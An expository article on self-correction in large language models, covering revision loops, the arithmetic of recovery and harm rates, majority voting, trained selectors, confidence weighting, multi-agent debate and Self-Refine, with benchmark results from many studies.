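# Self-correction in large language models and its dependence on explicit feedback

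## What self-correction is and what counts as feedback

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, write software and classify documents, but the first answer is often wrong. Self-correction is any procedure that checks this answer, and possibly replaces it, before anyone uses it. In the simplest version, the same model receives a second prompt to review its work and answer again. Other versions add a search engine, a program that runs the model's code, or a separate model trained to spot mistakes.

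Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether self-correction works, partly because they use the term for different things. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses it only for procedures in which a model rewrites an answer. The survey treats self-consistency, drawing several answers to one question and keeping the most frequent, as a rival method. In a wider sense self-consistency is self-correction too, since the most frequent answer may replace the first. The choice of definition matters less than how much new information the model gets between its first answer and its second, which can be a great deal or none, depending on the procedure.

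### The loop

Call the question x, the first answer y0, the verifier's output v and the revised answer y1. The verifier is whatever judges the answer: the same model under another prompt, a trained model, or an ordinary program. With M for the answering model and V for the verifier, one round looks like this:

```
y0 = M(x)
v  = V(x, y0)
y1 = M(x, y0, v)
```

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compares the answering model to a patient, the verifier to a doctor and the revision to a treatment.

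Suppose a shop wants to file each customer message under billing, delivery or returns. The message x reads, "The parcel came on Tuesday, and on Wednesday you charged me again." The model focuses on the parcel and answers y0 = delivery. A verifier compares the label with the message and returns feedback v, which says that the customer mentions the parcel without complaining about it and that the complaint concerns a charge. The model then answers y1 = billing. Checking an answer this way can also make a correct answer wrong. If the model had first answered "billing", a poor check might have drawn its attention to the parcel and led it to answer "delivery".

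Many procedures omit the middle line, so the model receives its old answer and an instruction to improve it, but no v. Kamoi and colleagues call this direct refinement. Other procedures run the loop again with y1 in place of y0. A verifier can also judge each line of a solution while the model is still writing, which makes sense for a proof but is of little use for a one-word label.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so something like the self-correction loop runs inside a single response. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) marked every point at which a candidate answer appeared in eight such models' responses to five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the re-examinations that followed confirmed the existing answer, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%.

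A revision can fail because the feedback is wrong or because the model does not act on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ruled out the first cause by using programs that report every remaining violation of a text's length and wording rules. After up to eight revisions, the 19 models' average success rates still ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%.

### Demonstrations and rationales

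The shop's prompt will usually contain more than the message, such as a few other messages with their correct labels. Each of these solved examples is called a demonstration. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, established the terms for prompts with different numbers of demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 at the time. Demonstrations affect the model only through the prompt and leave its internal parameters fixed, so swapping them for others changes how the model classifies without any retraining. Demonstrations can therefore serve as feedback as well as preparation.

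A model can also write an explanation, usually called a rationale, along with its label. With D for the demonstrations and r for the rationale, the first line of the loop becomes (r, y0) = M(D, x). A rationale gives the verifier something to inspect. For example, "delivery, because the customer writes about a parcel" reveals the mistake behind the label, which "delivery" alone would not. But these explanations may not be trustworthy. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy et al., 2021), people judged explanations that models wrote after seeing only a few examples. Average plausibility reached at most 51%, with GPT-3, compared with 76% for explanations written by humans. Today's models write far more fluently, but a fluent explanation can still accompany a wrong label.

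### Where feedback comes from and what it contains

Self-correction is intrinsic when the model receives no information beyond the question and its own output. The term comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A model that criticises its own answer and then answers again is still correcting itself intrinsically, however long the criticism, because the criticism came from the same model. External feedback comes from a source outside the model, such as a code interpreter, a search engine, labelled data, a separately trained checker or a person.

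Access to external tools can determine whether self-correction raises or lowers a model's score. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested one method, Reflexion, with and without such tools. On AQUA, a set of algebra problems, Reflexion raised the models' average score by 7.0 points with tools and lowered it by 12.9 without them. The test sets were small, with roughly 100 questions each. Reflexion's designers also built it with tools in mind, so removing them may hurt its performance more than that of a method designed to work without them.

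Oracle labels are correct answers used as external feedback. An experimenter uses them to tell the model that it is wrong or to decide when it should stop revising. Nobody has them in practice, because anyone who already knew the correct answers would not need the model.

Where feedback comes from is separate from how much information it contains. An explicit feedback signal is a message, given to the model before it revises, that contains some information about what is wrong or how to fix it. By this definition, the model's own remark that the complaint concerns a charge is explicit feedback, even though it is intrinsic, while "Check your answer" is not. A bare "wrong" from an answer key is a borderline case, because it indicates an error without identifying it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which uses one model to answer, criticise and rewrite in a loop, prompted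 for criticism that was "actionable" and "specific", meaning that it should propose a concrete change and point to the words that need it.

Explicit feedback can still be useless for a particular task. In *Enhancing Relation Extraction via Supervised Rationale Verification and Feedback*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2024) attribute existing methods' poor fit to relation extraction, the task of labelling how two things in a sentence relate, to two features of those methods. One is the feedback objective, which is the kind of error the checking step is instructed or trained to find. For example, a checker built to find calculation errors doesn't help with labelling relations in a customer's message, which contains no calculations.

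The other is the correction manner, or how a procedure uses feedback. It may have the model edit its draft, with y0 still in the prompt, as Self-Refine does, or answer afresh with a hint. It may also supply new demonstrations D′ and ask the original question again, so that y1 = M(D′, x) and the old answer is no longer in the prompt. For the shop, D′ might hold three messages that mention a parcel and complain about a payment. Li and colleagues argue that a second attempt without any demonstrations would be harder than the first, and that reusing the original ones would lead the model back to its original answer.

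### The arithmetic of one round

A revision changes accuracy in only two ways: it repairs wrong answers and it spoils right ones. The recovery rate R is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes correct. The harm rate H is the share of initially correct answers that revision makes wrong. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers on N questions. Then aN answers start out right and (1 − a)N start out wrong. Revision repairs R(1 − a)N of the wrong ones and spoils HaN of the right ones. Subtract, divide by N, and the result is

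change in accuracy = (1 − a) × R − a × H.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) derives the identity in this form. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same result with a "confidence level", equal to 1 − H, and a "critique score", equal to R.

Suppose revision corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers (the recovery rate, R) and spoils 5% of its right ones (the harm rate, H). If the model starts at 50% accuracy, then out of 100 questions it corrects 10 of 50 wrong answers and spoils 2.5 of 50 right ones, a gain of 7.5 points. If it starts at 80%, it corrects 4 of 20 and spoils 4 of 80, so accuracy doesn't change. If it starts at 90%, accuracy falls by 2.5 points. The break-even starting accuracy is R / (R + H), and revision lowers accuracy for any model that starts above it.

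Measured rates are consistent with this. The table uses counts from Zhang and results from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), all for intrinsic self-correction. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, SAT has logical formulas that the model must satisfy, and HLE has expert-level exam questions, here multiple-choice.

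| Model and test | First accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | Zhang |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | Zhang |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | +14.1 | Stav and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | +6.5 | Stav and colleagues |

The two Llama models correct the same fraction of their errors. The smaller one changes right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but it still gains 25 points because it started with so few right answers. DeepSeek's score on HLE also rose, even though it changed nearly two thirds of its correct answers to wrong ones.

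Some papers report these transitions as shares of all questions, which hides the contrast. By this measure, DeepSeek changed 14.5% of answers from wrong to right on SAT and 15.0% on HLE. The difference appears only when these figures are divided by the share of answers that were initially wrong.

The identity is true by definition for any single round. It is less reliable for forecasting, because a stronger model leaves harder questions unsolved, so its recovery rate may well fall as its accuracy rises.

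It also explains why oracle labels make a method look better than it is. If the experimenter stops revision whenever the answer is already right, H is zero and the change can't be negative. In the shop, a model that learns "delivery" is wrong has two labels left, and guessing between them at random corrects half the errors on average. If accuracy starts at 70%, it rises by 15 points without the model understanding the message.

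### What makes a comparison fair

Kamoi and colleagues sort self-correction procedures by what new information or tools the model has on its second attempt. In intrinsic self-correction, it has none. In fair-asymmetric correction, it has something that could not easily have helped on the first attempt, such as the error message from running a program it has just written. In unfair-asymmetric correction, it has something that could have helped on the first attempt, such as a web search switched on only for checking. They class procedures that rely on oracle labels as unrealistic. They categorize correction by a different model separately because it cannot show whether a model can improve its own answers.

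It follows that the first answer must have had the same information available as the revision. Studies of harmful language often fail this test because only the revision prompt tells the model to avoid such language, so the gain reflects an instruction that was missing from the opening prompt. Likewise, if the shop's checker can consult 500 labelled messages, the opening prompt should be able to draw its demonstrations from the same 500.

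Zhang's starting scores on GSM8K look too low. Qwen2.5-7B starts at 21.7%, while Yang and colleagues measured 91.9% for the chat version of that model on the same benchmark. A gap that wide suggests that Zhang's set-up made the models' first answers much less accurate than they could have been. The 25-point gain for the smaller Llama may therefore be largely recovery from a poor start.

The other test is whether the rival method gets the same computing budget. One round of answering, criticising and answering again takes three calls to the model, and two rounds take five, so self-correction should be compared with a vote among three or five answers. Many studies compare it only with a single first answer. Kamoi and colleagues use the information test to judge whether correction improves on a model's best effort, and the budget test to judge whether the final output beats other ways of getting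 an answer. A weak first answer is acceptable for the second purpose. Some users may care only about the final output, but both tests are needed to tell whether the feedback itself caused the improvement.

### From optimism to doubt

Early results looked very good. Madaan and colleagues reported an average improvement of about 20 points over seven tasks with no training or outside help, although scores in mathematics barely rose. By August 2023, Pan and colleagues had catalogued dozens of correction methods, and Liangming Pan later recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that people commonly believed models could fix their own mistakes unaided. Later that year, Huang and colleagues traced several of the reported gains in reasoning to oracle labels and found that accuracy fell without them. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues, first published in June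 2024, concluded that no study had reliably shown a model improving its best first answers in general tasks with feedback it produced from prompting alone. They made an exception for tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing one. They identified producing feedback as the bottleneck, since models could usually revise well when given reliable feedback. Stav and colleagues have since found significant intrinsic gains on all their benchmarks when they pooled five recent models. The most consistent improvement was on SAT, where a model can check its answer against the formula clause by clause.

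## Choosing among several answers by vote, trained selector or debate

A language model picks each next word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. A procedure can collect several answers and choose among them, instead of criticising and revising a single one. The simplest way to choose is to take the most common answer.

### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known voting method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave a model a few demonstrations with written-out reasoning, sampled 40 responses to each question, took the final answer from each, and returned the most frequent one. The count ignores the reasoning, so two responses that reach 18 by different routes count as two votes for 18. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from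 56.5% with a single response to 74.4% with 40. On the ARC-challenge science questions, it rose by only 3.5 points.

Self-consistency lacks the verification step of the verify-and-revise loop. The model generates every sample from the original prompt, without receiving the other samples or the result of the vote. Self-consistency can therefore return only an answer that the model has already produced. It also works only when a program can match the answers, as with numbers or labels, which rules out essays and most other open-ended writing.

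### The arithmetic of a vote

Take a question with two possible labels and draw five independent samples. If the model picks the right label 60% of the time, the vote is right whenever at least three samples are, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

For a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, the same sum gives 0.317. Voting amplifies whichever label the model already prefers, right or wrong. Most test sets contain both kinds of question, so the overall result depends on the mix:

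| Chance that one sample is right | Share of questions | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, vote of five | Accuracy, very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 60% | 68.3% | 100% |
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Both kinds together | 100% | 54% | 57.3% | 70% |

Using five times the computation therefore raises accuracy by 3.3 points, and accuracy cannot exceed 70% however many samples are drawn. If the shares were reversed, voting would lower accuracy from 46% to 42.7%.

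With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if it gets more than any other. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves in general that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote returns the right one falls to zero as the number of samples grows.

This matters a great deal for classification, where a model may lean towards a particular label. Suppose that any mention of a parcel biases the shop's model towards "delivery". It labels messages like the one about the double charge correctly only 20% of the time and answers "delivery" otherwise. A vote of five gets those messages right 5.8% of the time. Voting averages out errors that vary from sample to sample, but a systematic bias favours the same label in every sample, and the near-unanimous result looks like certainty. Methods that train a model on its own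 majority answers without labels carry the same risk.

### Shared errors in practice

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised the average accuracy of a small Qwen model from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of a small Llama model from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because large gains on a few problems, up to about 70 points, outweighed the losses.

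*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies a standard formula to competition mathematics to estimate how much shared errors reduce the benefit of extra samples. If the errors of two samples have an average correlation of ρ, then N samples are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight samples are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and a million to only 3.3. The paper concludes that prompting each sample to use a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, doesn't solve this problem.

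Polling different models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The weakest models' votes counted as much as the strongest models', which probably explains part of the gap. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

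*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, leaving each model otherwise unchanged. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model agreed was 30% without reasoning and 49% with it. This chance rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right became 2.7 times rarer, so the two effects roughly cancelled.

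### How much a better selector could add

A selector can beat the vote only when the right answer is among the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often that happens by drawing 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared at least once in 87.7%. A perfect selector could therefore have corrected only 43% of the vote's errors.

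Ma and Zhang also tested whether eight further attempts could overrule the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. When at least six had to agree, further reasoning by the same model almost never changed the result. Programs that the model wrote and a computer ran corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and spoiled no correct ones. Requiring only five to agree brought slightly more corrections, but also spoiled 0.7 correct answers per 100 cases. Eight attempts by a more accurate model could also correct a weaker model's votes, but Ma and Zhang found no clear advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

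### GRACE: a trained selector

*GRACE* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for step-by-step reasoning that chooses among candidate steps while the model is still working on the solution. It chooses using a discriminator, a small separate model that scores the correctness of a possible next step, given the question and the solution so far.

Training the discriminator requires examples of right and wrong steps, which people would normally have to label by hand. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this by using questions with known solutions. They sampled many solutions from the language model and kept those with a wrong final answer, since each must contain at least one mistake. An alignment algorithm then matched the steps of each wrong solution to those of the reference solution. For example, the reference might begin by multiplying 3 boxes by 6 pens to get 18, while the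 sampled solution begins by adding them to get 9. The algorithm pairs these two steps and, because the results differ, records them as a correct and an incorrect first step. The researchers used about 100,000 wrong solutions per task to train the discriminator to score the correct step of each pair higher than the incorrect one by at least a fixed margin.

When the model solves a new problem, it proposes several next steps, and each receives the score

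(1 − β) × log p + β × D,

where p is the probability that the language model gave the step, D is the discriminator's score and β sets the balance between them. GRACE adds the best step to the solution and repeats the process until it reaches an answer.

Choosing one step at a time can reach solutions that choosing among whole answers would miss. If each step of a four-step problem comes out right half of the time, a complete solution is right one time in 16. A perfect selector would then succeed 28% of the time when choosing among five complete solutions, and 88% of the time when choosing among five candidates at every step. Both procedures generate 20 steps. Real selectors are far from perfect, so the actual gains are smaller. The table gives accuracy in percent. The vote and the whole-solution verifier, a trained model that picks the best finished solution, used 40 samples for FLAN-T5 and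 20 for LLaMA.

| Model and test | Single answer | Vote | Whole-solution verifier | GRACE | GRACE plus vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Large, GSM8K | 26.9 | 33.3 | 20.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, GSM8K | 12.9 | 20.7 | 9.6 | 16.2 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, SVAMP | 32.8 | 52.4 | 26.1 | 49.7 | 55.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, MultiArith | 54.0 | 78.9 | 46.4 | 84.9 | 94.6 |

The whole-solution verifier did worse than taking a single answer, so training a selector does not guarantee a good one. GRACE on its own beat the vote in two of these four rows. Combining GRACE with the vote beat both in every row, which makes sense because the discriminator raises the chance that each sample is right, and the vote then amplifies it. Raising that chance from 40% to 60% on a question, for example, is enough for voting to start helping.

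However, the discriminator had more information than LLaMA, since it had learned from a whole training set of reference solutions while LLaMA had only six demonstrations in its prompt. These models are also very weak by today's standards, so they had much more room for improvement.

GRACE's discriminator provides external feedback but no explicit feedback signal, since the language model just continues from the step the discriminator kept. Li, Miao and colleagues later tried both GRACE and self-consistency on relation extraction, where answers have few steps to score.

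### Weighted votes and combined answers

A less resource-intensive method is to have the model rate its confidence in each answer and weight the votes accordingly. Suppose three sampled answers are "delivery", each with a confidence of 0.3, and two are "billing", each with 0.8. A plain vote selects "delivery" by three to two, but a weighted vote selects "billing" by 1.6 to 0.9. Weighting can't select an answer the model never sampled, such as "returns".

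Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested this on nine models and four benchmarks. Their best method asked the model whether each response was correct and used the probability it assigned to "1", meaning yes, as that response's score. They rescaled the scores before adding them up, using a setting that controls how far confidence can outweigh the number of votes. At one extreme all votes count equally, and at the other the single most confident response wins. With ten samples, accuracy was 1.1% higher in relative terms than with a plain vote. The saving in computation was larger, since a plain vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match ten weighted ones.

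A confidence-weighted vote needs scores that separate right from wrong answers to the same question, and even perfectly calibrated confidence may not do this. A model might give 95% to all its answers on easy questions and 5% to all its answers on hard ones, and be right exactly that often. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would not help weight the votes, because every answer to a given question would get the same score. When Taubenfeld and colleagues compared pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, their best method gave the right one the higher score 62.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

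Other studies found no clear gain from weighting the votes. Wang and colleagues had already weighted votes by each response's length-adjusted probability and scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none beat the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted votes chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. In one of the Qwen3 models, answers with a high probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

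These findings conflict less than they seem to. Taubenfeld and colleagues used about 17,000 questions and Althoubi used 1,171, so Althoubi could easily have missed a small accuracy gain of around 1%. The two studies also used different confidence signals, and Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned their rescaling on a tenth of the data.

A model can also read several of its own answers and write a new one, so it is not limited to the answers it has already given. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, put three responses into a prompt and asked for an improved solution, without asking the model to judge which response was best. They compared this with a vote among four responses, so both methods called the model four times. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 76.5% with one answer, 77.3% with the vote and 78.3%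 with the combined answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 41.1%, 40.4% and 42.2%. When the model had to pick one of the three responses, its GPQA score fell to 38.4%. Unlike voting, combining responses also works for code and conversation, where the gains over a single answer ranged from zero to about eight points.

### Debate and the martingale theorem

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model (the agents) answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. After a few rounds, a vote usually decides the final answer. A gain over a single answer could therefore come from the voting or from the agents reading one another's answers.

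In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of debate by counting the votes before any debate took place. They ran five agents on seven benchmarks, with three communication patterns and two, three or five rounds of debate. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% with a single agent, 76.9% with a vote on the initial answers, and at most 73.8% after debate. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate beat the initial vote on some benchmarks, including professional medicine for Qwen, but lowered the average score.

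Their explanation is a theorem about how an agent's belief changes. In the model, each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Formally, the weights define a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent samples before it responds. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

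Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 6 on "billing", the right answer, and 4 on "delivery", which is a 60% belief in "billing". Five agents answer, and each reads all five answers, its own included. On average three say "billing" and two say "delivery", so the weights become 9 and 6, and the belief is still 60%. In a lucky debate four agents say "billing" and the belief rises to 67%. In an unlucky one only two do, and it falls to 53%. Over many debates these movements cancel out. In general, if A is the total weight, n the number of answers read and p the belief in the right answer, then

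expected new belief = (A × p + n × p) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The result requires each agent to read answers from agents whose average belief matches its own. This condition holds at the start when identical agents all read each other's answers.

The theorem's most questionable assumption is that agents consider only how many agents gave each answer, and not the arguments for it. People who favour debate expect an agent to abandon a popular answer when it reads a good argument for another. Still, Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round. On these benchmarks, the arguments seem to have led agents away from the correct answer about as often as toward it.

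The theorem is about the average agent, so it doesn't by itself explain why the final vote got worse. A likely reason is that agents who have read the same answers share more mistakes, so their votes are less independent.

Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debate towards correct answers. In one version, they used oracle labels to stop an agent from changing its answer once it was right. With five rounds and every agent reading all the others' answers, this raised average accuracy from about 71% to 83%. This gain suggests that a signal identifying correct answers would help a lot. When they used the majority answer in place of the correct one, debate reached about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

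### Breaking the neutrality

Three papers from 2026 accept the theorem and propose ways to avoid its assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let each agent rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10. They proved that if confident answers are more likely to be right, and agents give them more weight, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. The proof is sound, but the result depends heavily on the first condition, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence accurately and take other agents' confidence into account.

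Zhu and colleagues also changed how a debate begins, by sampling ten answers and keeping the five that differ most. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one starting answer was right from 79% to 91%. But it also discards repeated answers, and a vote relies on repetition. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a perfect selector benefits from any chance of the right answer appearing, whereas a vote needs the right answer to be the most common. Zhu and colleagues' results reflect this. With diverse starting answers and no training, Llama-3.1-8B's debate score on GPQA was 32.1%, compared with 29.0% for a plain vote. On MMLU, a broad and easier test of knowledge, its debate score was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for a plain vote.

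Training and diversity together brought Llama to 35.2% on GPQA. A version trained to combine answers without a reward for accurate confidence reached 35.0%, so most of the gain did not come from that reward. The reward made a bigger difference elsewhere. For example, Qwen scored 93.2% on GSM8K with it and 89.3% without it.

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead questioned the assumption that agents only count answers. They added a term, the "private critique", for what an agent concludes from the arguments it reads. If the critique favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does, the agent's expected belief in that answer rises. If the critique only matches the existing belief, the expected belief stays the same, and the process is again a martingale. The benefit shrinks with each round because the accumulated weights make beliefs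 harder to shift, while the agents' answers grow more alike. Liu and colleagues therefore expect debate to help early and then help less or do harm, and they observed this pattern on three of their four benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues trained models on their own disagreements to improve the critique. The model solves a problem several times, reads two of its solutions, usually with different answers, and earns a reward if its next answer is correct. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B lowered average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 54.2% to 53.6%. After training on disagreements, debate raised it from 56.7% to 61.6%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to use conflicting arguments. It is weaker evidence that debate beats voting, because the debate used ten responses per question and the vote only five. The same trained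 model scored higher with a vote of 32 responses than with debate on the three benchmarks where they tried it, and they did not report a vote of ten.

Another option is to debate only when it is likely to help. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out that Hu and colleagues, in proving that debate can beat voting, assumed that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than any falsehood. In their own method, a leading agent answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only if the probabilities of the words in its answer indicate doubt. This decision depends on calibration across questions, which was useless for weighting votes. Across two models on MATH-500, answers were right 85.5% of the time when their least probable word had a probability of at least 0.99, compared with 50.9% when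 that probability was below 0.5.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the method scored 87.2% on MATH-500, compared with 86.4% for a vote of seven and 74.8% for ordinary debate. With GPT-4.1 mini, every method scored between 73.0% and 74.2%. The clearer benefit is lower token use (tokens are words or pieces of words). On Gemini, the method used about 1,100 tokens per question, while the vote used 5,200 and the debate 11,800.

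## Asking a model to criticise its own answer

In self-criticism, a model reads its own answer, writes down any faults it finds, and revises the answer with this criticism in the prompt. Unlike a vote, the criticism is explicit feedback about what may be wrong with the answer, but it comes from the model that made the mistake.

### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan and colleagues built Self-Refine from three prompts for a single model. The prompt p_gen asks for an answer, p_fb asks for feedback on that answer, and p_refine asks for an improved version. With f for the feedback, the loop looks like this:

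```
y[0] = M(p_gen, x)
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
    f[t] = M(p_fb, x, y[t])
    if f[t] contains a stop signal, or t has reached the limit: return y[t]
    y[t+1] = M(p_refine, x, y[0], f[0], ..., y[t], f[t])
```

The examples in the feedback prompt, p_fb, show drafts with good feedback, and those in the revision prompt, p_refine, also show the improved drafts. When the model revises, it sees all its earlier drafts and feedback, which should help it avoid repeating a mistake. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds of feedback and revision.

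In one example, a model has to write a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N, and its draft adds them one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better. The next draft uses the formula.

### Large gains in writing, almost none in mathematics

The table shows GPT-4's scores on all seven tasks.

| Task | What the score measures | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
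|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Judges' preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Judges' preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Judges' preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing with 20 to 30 required concepts | Concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
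| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

For the preference scores, judges saw two outputs and picked the better one, so the two conversation scores add up to 100. Two equally good systems would have scored 50 each. The 49-point gap means that the revised reply won about three out of four comparisons. That is a clear improvement, but it is not comparable to a 49-point gain in accuracy. The headline average of about 20 points mixes preference and accuracy scores.

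Madaan and colleagues compared one Self-Refine output with four ordinary ChatGPT outputs, and people preferred the revised one to all four. Drawing more samples therefore does not seem to explain the preference for revised outputs.

At least one of the other gains came largely from the prompts. Huang and colleagues noticed that the opening prompt for the required-concepts task did not clearly tell the model to use all the concepts, while the feedback prompt had it look for missing ones. When they added the instruction to the opening prompt, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered more concepts than Self-Refine's revised drafts had, and applying self-correction to these new drafts lowered coverage.

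Mathematics is different because the model has to notice an error that may be in a single line of a plausible solution. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases from mathematics and code optimisation in which revision had failed. The feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. The model carried out good feedback badly in only 6%. The sample is small, but it suggests that revision fails mainly because the criticism is poor. Self-Refine later failed on relation extraction as well.

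### Separate prompts for answering, checking and revising

In the multi-agent form of self-criticism, each role has its own name and prompt, such as answerer, checker and reviser, but one model can play all three. The answerer receives the question. The checker receives the question and the answer, and returns a criticism. The reviser receives the question, the answer and the criticism, and writes the final answer.

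Stav and colleagues used this form for BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 difficult tasks. They prompted the checker to act as a "strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic" and to assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong. The checker may report an error only if it can name a specific mistake, and it may not propose its own answer. If it finds no mistake, the reviser should keep the original reasoning.

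The main difference from continuing a conversation is that the checker reads the answer as someone else's. For some word games, Stav and colleagues made this explicit by telling the model that another player had suggested the move.

### Removing the answer key

Huang and colleagues wanted to know how much of the reported improvement in reasoning came from the model's own criticism. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, they followed earlier studies and used the known correct answers (oracle labels) to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model revised every answer. CommonSenseQA has everyday questions with five options, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. The figures are accuracy in percent.

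| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds with oracle labels | One round without | Two rounds without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

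With labels, every score rose. Without them, every score was lower after two rounds than at the start.

The gains with labels are weak evidence of self-correction, because random guessing can produce similar or larger ones. On CommonSenseQA, a program could replace each wrong answer with a random choice from the options not yet tried. On average, the first guess would correct a quarter of the errors and the second a third of the rest, so two rounds correct half of the errors and four rounds correct all of them. Two rounds of guessing would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by criticising itself. GPT-4 would reach 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reached by criticising itself.

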